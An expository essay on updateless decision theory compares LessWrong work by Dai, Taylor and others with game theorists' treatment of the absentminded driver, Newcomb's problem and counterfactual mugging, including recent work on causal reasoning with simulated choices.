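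½[100y + 700(1 − y)] + ½[1,000y⁹ + 700(1 − y)⁹].

This function is convex, so its maximum is at one of the endpoints, and its value is higher at y = 0 than at y = 1.

The figure of $910 is an average over deciders. It gives the tails donation nine times the weight of the heads donation because there are nine deciders after tails and one after heads, although the charity receives the tails donation only once. It also assumes that if one decider switches to yea, the others do too. A decider who expects the others to say nay can expect a donation of only 0.1·100 = $10 from saying yea, and so has no reason to depart from the best plan, which is nay for everyone. But yea for everyone is also stable, since a lone switch to nay would lower the decider's expectation from $910 to $70. Only comparing whole plans in advance shows that yea for everyone is the worse of the two.

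Benja gives a more extreme version with a million people and a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. After heads, everyone has to answer; after tails, only one random person does. Humanity survives if the answers match the coin. A person who has to answer should think heads about a thousand times as likely as tails, but a policy of answering "heads" saves humanity only 0.1 per cent of the time, while answering "tails" saves it 99.9 per cent of the time. Benja calls this a "probably counterfactual mugging", because the reason for answering "tails" comes from worlds that the person's evidence makes very improbable but doesn't rule out.

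### Numbered copies

Dai's coordination problem, which led to UDT 1.1, needs two information sets, "my number is 1" and "my number is 2". If the copies choose option A with probabilities a and b, each expects

10[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

dollars. This has its maximum of 10 where one copy always chooses A and the other always chooses B. The tree model therefore includes the correction that Dai had to add to his first rule, because its solution is a whole strategy.

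At a = b = ½, each copy expects $5 and neither can gain by changing its own choice, so an agent that reconsiders one choice at a time could stay there.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulated choice

Every choice in the trees so far has belonged to somebody who really makes it, but this need not hold in problems with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box, because people who do so can expect to find the million. Causal decision theorists take both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

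If the predictor works by perfectly simulating the agent, the tree has two decision nodes on the same path, first the simulated choice and then the real one. The agent can't tell which choice it is making, so both nodes belong to one information set.

| Simulated choice | Real choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 |
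| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

If the agent takes one box with probability q at each node, its ex ante payoff is

1,000,000q² + 1,001,000q(1 − q) + 1,000(1 − q)² = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q).

This rises steadily with q, so the best strategy is q = 1, always taking one box. The agent is absentminded in the same sense as the driver, but it gains nothing by randomising because the squared terms cancel.

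A causal reasoner can reach the same answer. Every run contains one simulated choice and one real one, so halfers and thirders agree that the agent should give each a probability of 1/2. If the present choice is the simulated one, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If it is the real one, taking one box costs $1,000. The expected gain is

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

The causal reasoner would prefer one box even if the probability of being in the simulation were much smaller, as long as it was above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

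Counterfactual mugging also needs a node for the simulation. After tails, the real agent chooses whether to pay Omega. After heads, Omega's simulated agent chooses, believing the coin landed tails. The two nodes share an information set, and the ex ante payoff is the usual 4,950x, where x is the probability of paying.

No path in this tree passes through both nodes, and the agent has had the same experience at each, so it has perfect recall. The best plan is therefore time-consistent, so planning and acting no longer conflict. An agent that hears "tails" gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation and expects to gain by paying. But this works because the agent in this tree hasn't learned how the coin landed. In the original story it had, which is why paying looked foolish. cousin_it reports that some people accept the extra node, while others feel that it leads to confusing questions about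 what an observation is.

### How far simulations can rescue causal reasoning

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) proves a general version of this agreement for agents that act only on their present observation. CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, another name for thirding. As in Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3, a causal thirder never has a reason to abandon the best policy.

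That result covers exact copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether suitable beliefs about being simulated could do the same for predictors and other agents that only resemble the decision-maker. They begin with a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. Taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante, and taking both is worth $251,000. One can model this predictor as tossing a coin, filling the box at random after heads and simulating the agent after tails. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation and a thirder assigns 1/3, and both take one box.

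In the general setting, parts of the world called "dependants" act with probabilities that depend on the agent's policy through a dependence function F. An exact copy has F(q) = q, and the 75 per cent predictor fills the box with probability F(q) = ¼ + ½q. Cooper and colleagues compute the ex ante payoff evidentially, as the expected payoff given each policy. They then look for beliefs under which a causal reasoner would willingly follow the best policy.

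Their most direct method replaces each dependant with a fixed number of simulations and a rule for responding to them. This is possible exactly when F is a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. For example, a predictor that acts with probability 4q(1 − q) always acts when q = ½ but never acts when the agent always chooses the same option. No finite number of simulations can reproduce this, because when q = ½ they will sometimes all give the same result, and the predictor would then have to respond as it does to an agent that always chooses that option, without acting.

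If F is only continuous, simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and some sequence of policies that a causal thirder accepts in the approximate problems approaches the best policies in the real one. If F is also differentiable, so that its slope is defined everywhere, simulations can match its response to small changes in the agent's policy, which is enough because the causal test depends only on such changes. Cooper and colleagues also give a method without simulations, Generalised Generalised Thirding, which weights each dependant using its response to small changes in the policy. Under either method for differentiable F, a policy passes the causal test exactly when the slope of the ex ante payoff in the direction of each action is zero or negative. The best policy therefore always passes, but so does any policy where all the slopes are zero, and the worst policy can be one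 of these.

Their main example shows what the agent has to believe. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are suspects in a robbery, and each can cooperate with the other or testify against her. Theodora wakes twice to make the choice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does and 2 if neither does. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

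F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times at each awakening and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should assign probability 6/7 to being one of her sister's simulations. With that belief, three policies pass the causal test.

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante payoff |
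|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third is the best available policy and the second is the worst.

In another version of the story, F contains a square root, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces it. The best policy is to cooperate with certainty. Cooper and colleagues justify this policy with two different sets of beliefs, one giving Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself and the other 1/6. Many other values would also work. Because the probability can vary so freely without affecting the choice, it looks more like a weight chosen to make causal reasoning agree with the plan than an estimate of where Dorothea is. Cooper and colleagues are open about setting out to find beliefs that justify good policies.

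The method fails when F is discontinuous. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any positive probability that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real drinker, it gains by drinking. If it is part of the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So it prefers to drink if it gives any positive probability to being the real drinker. Cooper and colleagues prove that a theory of self-locating belief can avoid this only if it lets the agent give probability to situations that its own policy rules out, deny that it might be an exact copy of itself, or deny that its choice affects what such a copy does.

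### Whether a prediction is a decision

All these rescues treat the predictor's model of the agent as a place where the agent chooses. Cooper and colleagues offer a functional argument for this. Whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves, so an agent that is sure the prediction will match its own choice can treat the prediction as an exact copy. The argument is strongest when the predictor runs the agent's decision procedure. For example, an AI system that can't distinguish a simulated test environment from the real one is making choices in both.

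It is weaker when the predictor only has evidence about the agent. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that reads the agent's genes at birth. Nothing in the genes deliberates about boxes. The obvious tree for this case has a chance move that fills the opaque box with some fixed probability f, followed by one real choice. The payoff is then

1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0, so the agent takes both boxes. The modeller has settled Newcomb's problem by deciding whether to draw the prediction as a choice or as chance. An ordinary tree has no third option, because the probabilities of chance moves can't vary with the agent's strategy.

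Looking at the problem ex ante doesn't settle the matter either. After birth, a causal planner can't affect a prediction based on genes by committing to one box, so it would still plan to take both, but if it could somehow choose before birth, and so affect the genes, it would plan to take one. An evidential planner takes one box at any of these times. "The best policy in advance" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone has decided which dependences count. Cooper and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by including F in the problem itself. They can then rank policies without any simulated node, and they need the node or its equivalent only to make a causal reasoner agree with the ranking.

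Treating the prediction as the agent's own decision also strains the idea of an information set. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma may reason alike while wearing shoes of different colours. The causal rescue works only if each twin gives some probability to being the other, even while looking at her own shoes. A predictor that reads source code raises a different difficulty, because it could calculate the agent's probabilities without sampling a choice. Cooper and colleagues tried letting the agent identify with such a predictor, and found that the resulting recommendations were neither optimal in advance nor intuitive.

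The simulated agent must also care about what happens outside the simulation. If it cares only about itself, a million dollars in somebody else's box gives it no reason to take one box. One commenter on Benja's post imagines reasoning, "For the good of the world outside my simulation", a motive a selfish agent lacks. Benja goes further and asks the agent to consider that it may be a computation nobody is running, and that its answer still matters because the person who is really asked will reason in the same way.

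Some philosophers and LessWrong writers avoid simulations by saying that the agent chooses what its decision procedure outputs. That choice determines both the prediction and the act, whereas an agent in the simulation account can affect only one of them at a time. Dai's original rule belongs with these views, because it counts every program that must logically give the same output. cousin_it's tree gives the same answer as Dai's rule if the modeller draws a node wherever such a program runs. Another commenter, lackofcheese, remarked that people can agree on the best strategy for a given diagram but still need "a theory that says the diagram should be drawn THIS way". This seems right, because updateless decision theory gives a controversial instruction about what to put in the game tree, which is then used to calculate the best strategy.

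### Agents that can't randomise separately

The tree model also assumes that the agent randomizes independently each time it reaches an information set. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on cousin_it's post, questioned this assumption for copies. Suppose two identical copies in identical situations each choose A or B and win only if they choose differently. If each independently chooses A with probability q, they win with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most ½. If both are deterministic, they always choose the same option and lose. Garrabrant thought it was an empirical question whether copies randomize independently or behave deterministically.

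cousin_it replied that it seems reasonable to let the absentminded driver toss a coin. Garrabrant agreed, since two intersections can look the same to the driver without being the same in every physical respect. A coin toss can also appear in the tree as an extra action that leads to a chance node. But a deterministic program has no such action. If Omega simulates it and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes the simulation doesn't choose, the program can't win the dollar without an outside source of randomness. Garrabrant concluded that there are two kinds of updateless agent, deterministic and randomising, and that both deserve study.

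A commenter on Schwarz's blog had noticed the same problem in 2008. Two perfect duplicates in a deterministic world seem able to raise their expected payoff from 1 to 1.25 by tossing coins. But their coins must land the same way, so they still make matching choices, which the coins were meant to prevent.

cousin_it thought the difference mattered little in these toy problems, apart from the driver's. That is true of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, whose payoffs are linear in the agent's probabilities. It matters a great deal to the causal rescue. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor simulates it and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation declines. With independent coins, choosing a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If the simulated and real choices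 must match, every purchase loses $1 and the best policy is to decline. But whatever the agent expects the simulation to do, the box the simulation is less likely to take contains the $3 with probability at least ½. An agent that gives any probability to being the real one will therefore want to buy, and changing its beliefs about where it is doesn't help.

### When everyone has the same payoff

Treating ten deciders as one player leaves open why each of them should do their part. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018), cousin_it suggested an answer. If all the players receive the same payoff, everyone following the jointly best policy is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by switching would raise everyone's payoff, and the original policy would not have been the best. Each player can therefore follow the policy for ordinary reasons, without proving theorems about how the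 others' minds work. cousin_it had long said that updateless decision theory was unusable in real life because it required such proofs, and thought this version could be used.

The argument applies to the driver, Psy-Kosh's problem and Dai's numbered copies, but not to the prisoner's dilemma, because the players there value the same outcome differently. cousin_it regards this as a sensible boundary, since the prisoner's dilemma is the only case where anyone has an incentive to cheat.

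Equilibrium reasoning can also find answers that UDT 1.0, the earliest form of the theory, misses. Suppose an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which of two buttons each should press. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing otherwise. Each does better by obeying, whatever the other does. But as cousin_it understands it, UDT 1.0 considers only the provable consequences of what everyone with the same instruction does. If Alice and Bob have different instructions, Alice's obedience alone doesn't determine the payoff, so UDT 1.0 may be unable to prove what she wins by obeying. UDT 1.1 compares complete mappings from instructions to buttons and finds that always obeying wins each of them $500.

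Commenters pointed out that a Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome. If the other deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem have settled on yea, a single decider who says nay makes things worse. One commenter suggested saying that a player is justified in assuming that the others follow the best policy, rather than that the player doesn't need the assumption. cousin_it accepted this wording but remained very unsure about the idea. The idea also doesn't settle the dispute about predictors, because the argument applies to Newcomb's problem only if the simulated agent counts as a player and wants the real agent to get the money.

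## Did game theorists already hold the core of updatelessness?

Under updateless decision theory, the absentminded driver should continue with probability 2/3. Game theorists had published that answer twelve years before Wei Dai proposed the theory. The claim that they also anticipated the theory itself requires three premises: that the part of updatelessness likely to last is the ranking of policies by ex ante payoff, that game theory already had this ranking and theorems about it, and that game theorists accepted that a rational agent should carry out the top-ranked policy. Someone could accept the theorems and still doubt the third premise.

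### How much of the theory is the ranking?

Some of the best evidence that the ranking is central comes from Dai, who discussed the driver on LessWrong later in 2009 and wrote that on problems of this kind the theory essentially amounts to planning-optimality. Dai models the trip as a world-program that calls the agent S at each intersection, with a fresh random string each time. S works out that the average payoff is highest if it exits on a third of the possible strings, and does so. A game theorist would call this a behavioural strategy with p = 2/3, with the random strings in place of a coin.

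The calculation compares complete mappings from strings to actions, but the rule Dai had published that August chose an output for one input at a time. Dai fixed this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete mapping. Game theorists never needed this fix, because a strategy in game theory already specifies what to do at every information set.

Other definitions have the same two parts, a ranking and an instruction to act on it. Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* describes an updateless agent as one that computes the policy with the highest expected utility and then takes the action it specifies. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that an agent following the theory does whatever would have seemed wisest beforehand.

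Almost anyone can accept the ranking of policies, even people who think an agent should abandon the best policy once it knows more, unless something binds it to that policy. If the ranking is the core of updatelessness, game theorists certainly had the core. But the dispute over updatelessness is about whether to act on the ranking after learning something that makes another act look better.

Philosophers had defended something close to that instruction before Dai. In his theory of "resolute choice", from a 1990 book, Edward McClennen argued that it can be rational to follow through on a plan even when the next step, taken by itself, has become harmful. Ken Binmore listed the book in the references of his note on the driver, so at least one game theorist in the debate knew of it. But unlike a resolute agent, Dai's program need not have made a plan before it receives its input.

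The premise also depends partly on the word "lasting." The theory's proponents wanted it to cover facts the agent could compute, such as digits of pi, but Dai has since doubted that anyone knows how to state that part. Someone who expects that part to fail can reasonably say that ex ante ranking is what will remain. This seems a fair description of what people can now state exactly.

### The same theorem twice

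Game theorists also had theorems about the ranking. For example, Proposition 3 of Piccione and Rubinstein shows that a planning-optimal strategy is always action-optimal if the agent's beliefs come from frequencies. Decision theorists later had the same result in different vocabulary, in Taylor's 2016 theorem.

Taylor starts with an environment that moves through a series of states, partly by chance and partly in response to the agent's actions. In each state the agent makes an observation, and it remembers nothing else, so a policy gives action probabilities for each observation. Play ends on reaching a terminal state, which has a utility. For a given policy, let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a once in s and following the policy from then on. The policy is locally optimal if every action it uses on an observation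 o has the highest value of

Σ F(s) × Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce o. The weights F(s) are a thirder's beliefs before anyone divides them by their total. Taylor proves that every policy with the highest expected utility from the start is locally optimal in this sense.

In the driver's case, both intersections produce the same observation, and a driver with policy p visits the first once and the second p times on average. Exiting therefore scores 1·0 + p·4 = 4p, and continuing scores 1·(4 − 3p) + p·1 = 4 − 2p. These scores are equal only at p = 2/3, where both are 8/3. Piccione and Rubinstein divide by the average number of visits, 5/3, and get 8/5 for each action.

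| | Proposition 3 (1997) | Taylor's theorem (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A finite decision tree | States that play may revisit, with a finite expected number of steps |
| What the agent can tell apart | Information sets | Observations |
| Belief about location | Each node's share of expected visits | Expected visits to each state, not divided by the total |
| Change the agent considers | One action now, with the strategy fixed elsewhere | The same |
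| Result | Planning-optimal implies action-optimal | Globally optimal implies locally optimal |
| Converse | False | False |

The proofs also share an idea, which is to move a little probability from one action to another and show that the ex ante payoff changes in proportion to the difference between the actions' values at the moment of acting. Piccione and Rubinstein do this by differentiating a polynomial, while Taylor adds up the small gains at each state a run visits.

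Treating each node as a state and each information set as an observation turns a finite tree into one of Taylor's environments. Anything the agent remembers becomes part of what it observes. The two frameworks still differ in two ways, neither of which changes the substance. Taylor lets play return to an earlier state, so a run may have no maximum length, and some of his environments therefore can't be translated back into finite trees. At information sets that play never reaches, Piccione and Rubinstein impose no condition, while in Taylor's formula all the weights are zero, so every action passes.

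Taylor seems to have found the result independently. The post does not cite the 1997 papers and compares its analysis with research on memoryless POMDPs, problems in which an agent sees only part of its environment's state and must act on its latest observation. Researchers in that area usually look for local optima when the agent does not yet know how its environment works. Commenters pointed out that the theorem was already in Piccione and Rubinstein's article and that Aumann, Hart and Perry had also discussed it.

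The post's own contribution is to interpret the two sides of the theorem as positions that philosophers and forum writers had been defending separately. One side corresponds to updateless decision theory, and the other to causal decision theory with thirder beliefs. Taylor also hoped the local condition would lead to fast algorithms in some cases, since searching for the best policy directly is slow.

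People sometimes shorten the result to "UDT = CDT + SIA", which overstates it. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the end of the road 2. The best policy is to always continue, which earns 2. But a driver who always exits must be at the first intersection, and continuing once would mean taking the second exit for 0. A causal thirder therefore has no reason to stop always exiting, even though it earns half as much as always continuing. Finding the best policy still requires comparing whole policies in advance.

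Game theorists had proved the theorem, but only a few worked on such problems. Piccione and Rubinstein write that traditional game theory had excluded imperfect recall since Kuhn introduced the distinction in 1953. They name only a handful of exceptions, including work by Isbell in 1957, Steve Alpern in 1988 and Binmore in 1992, and suspect that unclear interpretation had put people off. A typical economist of the 1990s would have known the case with perfect recall, where the best plan made in advance is still best when the time comes to act.

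### What game theorists recommended in 1997

The strongest evidence that game theorists also accepted the plan as a norm comes near the end of Piccione and Rubinstein's original article, where they call commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". In the next sentence, they admit that they have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox. In their reply to the other contributors, they were "still confused about its resolution".

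They may have been sure which strategy a driver should be committed to, but unsure how a driver who is free to reconsider should reason. Or they may have thought the plan correct in both cases, and been puzzled only about what was wrong with the tempting argument against it. Either reading would reconcile these remarks, but the second would put their view close to Dai's.

The reply fits the first reading better. It says that problems like the driver's "can be reasonably analyzed in a variety of ways" and that decision theory and game theory cannot give sharp answers to them. It also cites, without objection, arguments by Binmore and Barton Lipman that a strategy other than the ex ante optimum is reasonable. People who thought every rational driver must follow the plan would probably have objected.

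Their remark also concerns a driver who learns nothing about chance events on the way, whereas in counterfactual mugging the agent learns that the coin landed tails. Even on the more generous reading, the "normative rule" does not clearly require that agent to pay.

Aumann, Hart and Perry endorsed the plan more firmly. In their note on the forgetful passenger, they sum up their paper on the driver as showing that "one should do what one planned to do". But their reason is that the plan also passes a test at the moment of action. They write in the driver paper's abstract that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but involve no inconsistency.

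One can tell whether someone follows the plan as a principle or because it passes that test by looking at problems where the plan fails the test.

| Problem | Best policy in advance | Check of the present action alone |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with a coin | Continue with probability 2/3 | Agrees |
| Match-nature game, after seeing chance move left | Stop | Agrees, because the later guess stays fixed at "right" |
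| Driver without a coin | Always continue | Rejects both "always continue" and "always exit" |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails, with no simulated choice | Pay | Refuse |

Aumann and colleagues set aside the case where the driver has no coin to randomize with, although this case is no harder than the others for an updateless agent. The plan and the test also give different answers in one of Board's variants of the driver's problem. Board also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

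Several other contributors to the symposium also arrived at 2/3, but the agreement was more limited than it can look. Each proposal removes the conflict with the plan by limiting what the driver may believe or change. Under updateless decision theory, the conflict remains and the agent should follow the plan.

In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, the philosopher Milano and the game theorist Perea (2023) reject the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 for a driver who is free to choose on the road. They argue that this driver should continue with probability 0.53. They recommend 2/3 only for a driver who has to choose in advance and cannot change the choice later, whom they compare to a passenger.

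Milano and Perea could make 2/3 optimal again in their model by replacing Bayes' rule with a procedure called imaging, but they reject imaging because it exposes the driver to a set of bets with a guaranteed loss. On seeing an intersection, the driver can rule out having already taken the first exit. Bayes' rule spreads the probability of that possibility over all the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. Imaging instead moves all of it to the most similar remaining possibility, which is being at the first exit and about to take it.

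Milano and Perea also deny that the driver can justify a commitment as Ulysses could. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the sirens' song to make him irrational, but the driver expects to reason well on the highway. Normally a rational agent's present beliefs should agree with the beliefs it expects to hold later, a principle Bas van Fraassen called Reflection. Milano and Perea explain that Reflection fails here because the driver will not know when the later time has come. The driver is certain to reach the first exit but cannot recognise it as the first.

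Milano and Perea agree with Dai that 2/3 is the better plan at the bar, but they disagree about whether the driver should still judge from that point of view once he is on the road. So even if the answer was obvious to game theorists in 1997, at least one of them disputed it in 2023.

Other game theorists build the commitment into their definitions, as Halpern and Pass do in their ex ante equilibrium. Someone who uses such a definition has not said what a player without a commitment should do.

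### Why not recompute the plan?

Dai's 2009 discussion was partly an attempt to understand why Aumann, Hart and Perry had bothered with action-optimality. It needs a probability of being at the first intersection, it accepts some inferior strategies, and without a coin it accepts none. A driver could instead remember the best plan, or work it out afresh at each intersection, and carry it out. Dai warned readers against explaining this by calling the experts crazy, and offered some guesses:

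- The solution was too simple to publish.
- It ignored the probability of being at the first intersection, which intuitively ought to matter.
- The experts wanted advice for humans, who would find the solution too alien to accept or follow.
- They were not thinking of an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory it wants.
- Aumann's background in game theory made a solution that looked like an equilibrium seem more natural than it was.
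- They were solving one case of time inconsistency and did not have the whole collection of such puzzles in front of them.

A forum member called Perplexed replied that Dai had misread the paper. In Perplexed's view, its authors never abandoned planning-optimality and were showing how to reason correctly if one insists on reasoning from the intersection. Perplexed read their example with three exits as an extended argument for planning. In that example, some inferior strategies pass the action-stage test and even seem to yield more than the best plan. Perplexed also found Dai's list of guesses condescending and thought Dai should have checked with the experts before diagnosing their mistake.

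Dai answered with a passage from the paper, according to which the driver should coordinate before setting out. A driver who chose the best plan at that stage has no problem. One who mistakenly chose another action-optimal strategy should keep to it on the road, and one who chose something else, or nothing, will have to think hard at the intersection. Dai asked why hard thinking would be necessary if the driver could simply do the planning calculation there.

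Perplexed and Dai ended up with nearly the same reading of the paper, in which the driver computes the best plan at the start and remembers it, then at each intersection works out which strategies are action-optimal and picks the one that matches the plan. Perplexed was right that the paper recommends the same behaviour as the plan, and Dai was right that it does not recommend recomputing the plan on the road.

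The three-exit road shows that this can matter. Its exits pay 7, 0 and 22, and driving past them all pays 2. A driver who mistakenly set out with p = 1/2 averages 6.5 by keeping to it, as the passage advises, while one who always recomputes takes the first exit every time and gets 7.

The passage's advice is still sensible for a driver who has followed p = 1/2 so far and recomputes for the first time at this intersection. This driver may already have passed the first exit. Based on how often such a driver reaches each intersection, the chances of being at the first, second and third are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and exiting and continuing each have an expected payoff of 50/7. Recomputing is beneficial as a standing habit because a driver with the habit never gets past the first exit, but someone who starts recomputing partway along the road has no expected gain from it.

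Perplexed suspected that recomputing would also fail in more complicated problems, and sketched one. A driver sees a billboard with the day's lunch menu at a favourite restaurant and turns left or right depending on the menu. The driver then meets identical intersections on a day too cloudy to tell north from south. Perplexed thought the driver should switch to the action-stage calculation after acting on the billboard.

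No example of this kind can beat planning in advance. Any combination of planning and rechecking is itself a strategy, because it leads the driver to take each action with some probability at each information set. The best plan is at least as good as every strategy, and it already includes instructions for each menu. Recomputing can go wrong if several plans tie for best, because the driver might pick different ones at different places. A program can avoid this by always breaking ties the same way, which a person may find harder.

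Dai conceded during the exchange that updateless decision theory was so far mostly a theory for one agent and that extending it to several looked really hard. Another participant described the theory as passing the decision to an imaginary agent at the planning stage. If a problem has several such planners with different aims, the usual difficulties of game theory return. Game theorists had spent decades on those difficulties, so they were well ahead on this point.

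Dai's guess about the probability of being at the first intersection looks right, and writers on LessWrong also wanted an answer that used this probability. One participant in Dai's thread complained that the updateless answer works but never uses it, and so doesn't satisfactorily explain what the driver should believe. Dai's guess about Aumann's background also has some support, since a footnote in the paper describes the action-optimal strategy as an equilibrium between the driver at this intersection and the driver at the other one.

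### A program that can erase itself

The guess about self-modifying AI was about Aumann, Hart and Perry and may be true of them, but it is not true of everyone in the symposium. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who runs a program at each intersection and can type N to erase it and install another. They also endorse Binmore's call for algorithmic models of players. Rubinstein had published a paper in 1986 on finite automata playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the 1997 article suggests that research on such machines can be read as studying imperfect recall, because telling different histories apart takes the players effort.

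Piccione and Rubinstein treat the self-replacing program differently than Dai would have. They evaluate the replacement from the intersection, where erasing a program that outputs 2/3 can look worthwhile.

We can also evaluate the keystroke from the bar. A driver who always types N erases the program at the first intersection and continues with the replacement's probability, p\*, for the whole trip, which is worth 4p\* − 3p\*². With p\* = 1/3 this is 1, compared with 4/3 for a driver who always types Y, and no p\* does better than 4/3. An updateless driver treats the keystroke as part of the policy and so never has a reason to type N. Piccione and Rubinstein could have done this calculation, but they used the program to test for consistency on the road and did not ask which program, including the keystroke, the driver should install at the start.

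Dai's guess is more accurate as a description of the profession. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves complain that economists commonly leave out the procedural aspects of decision making, and they suspect this was one reason their example provoked such a strong response.

Self-modification also gave decision theorists an argument that the 1997 papers lack. A commenter on Taylor's post asked why anyone should prefer the updateless policy to the other policies that pass the causal test, since some of those have a higher expected payoff once the agent has made its first observation. Answering that the updateless policy has the highest ex ante payoff would be circular. The commenter first suggested that an agent following the updateless policy will not want to modify itself or hide future evidence from itself. The commenter also suggested that the policy is simpler, that it carries over better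 to problems without randomisation, and that it makes sense if all possible worlds are real.

The argument from self-modification is good for someone designing an agent, or for an agent that can still choose how it will decide later. It has less force for an agent that starts reasoning only after the coin has landed tails. That agent could ask why it should care whether an earlier version of itself would have wanted to change. Still, the people who developed updateless decision theory tried to answer this question, which the game theorists who called the plan obviously right had not done.

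### Which commitments pay, and which act is rational

Some people think the two sides are answering different questions. One question is which commitments are beneficial, and the other is which act is rational for an agent already in the situation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that much of academic philosophers' lack of interest in LessWrong's decision theories comes from a disagreement about words, including what "right" means and what decision theory is for.

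This explains much of the 1997 debate. If the driver must choose a probability at the bar, the answer is 2/3, and nobody in the debate offers a strategy with a higher ex ante payoff. The answers differ only when the driver is free to reconsider. This also makes Piccione and Rubinstein's two remarks consistent, because the "normative rule" answers the question about commitment, while their confusion is about reconsideration.

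A variant of a thought experiment by the philosopher Will MacAskill separates the questions more clearly. An agent, alone in the universe, has to take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if a long-dead predictor expected the agent to take it even on seeing a bomb inside. Otherwise it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent can see a bomb in the left-hand box.

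Judged in advance, a policy of taking the right-hand box makes hours of cleaning almost certain, while taking the left-hand box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of a terrible death. Both sides can agree that the left-hand policy is better unless the death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. They disagree about what to do once the bomb is in plain view. On the commitment view, one can say that taking the left-hand box is irrational at that point, even though it would have been good to be an agent who would take it.

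Dai and Meacham would not accept this description of their position. They hold that an agent should perform the act that the best policy prescribes, even if the agent never committed to anything. Translating their theory into advice about commitments removes the part that their opponents reject, and so partly favors the opponents' view.

The difference also affects behaviour, even in an ordinary game tree without predictors. A driver on the three-exit road who never made a plan has no commitment to honour, and three strategies pass the action-stage test. According to the passage Dai quoted, this driver has some hard thinking to do. An updateless driver does the calculation that would have been right at the bar and takes the exit.

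## When no game tree is given

The driver at the bar starts with a game tree that shows every exit, payoff and probability. Game theory takes such trees as given, but an agent in the world has to work out its own tree and which prior to use. The people who developed updateless decision theory asked how an agent could do this, which is the best argument that the decision-theoretic framing adds something.

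Dai recalled in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that UDT looked like a clear advance in its early days. It seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody yet knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin in the original counterfactual mugging, which Nesov had posted earlier that year, with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid when the digit was even. As with the coin, an agent that gives each parity a probability of ½ expects $4,950 from a policy of paying. But no consistent world has an odd 10,000th digit, and Omega still has to know what the agent would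 do in the impossible case.

Nesov answers that Omega performs surgery on the agent's code. If the problem uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, Omega now owes the reward to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. The agent's program contains a step that calculates the digit and tests whether it is odd. Omega overwrites the result with "even" and runs the rest of the program. A program that pays only when the digit is odd then pays nothing and gets no reward. Nesov adds that one can also treat the digit's position as random. If a coin toss decides between positions 10,000 and 10,001, the problem has an ordinary chance move and no impossible branch.

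Dai objected that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if the digit were different. If Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, for example, what the agent does in a world where 0 is odd would depend on how Omega's program works. But there is an objective answer to what the agent would do if someone told it the digit was even, because one can run its program on that input.

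Dai also suggested that Nesov's version may really be about uncertainty over one's own code. An agent whose test result is "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has tampered with the test. On this reading, the real and simulated choices share an information set, and the ordinary tree model applies. But this works only if the agent can't detect the tampering by checking the digit another way.

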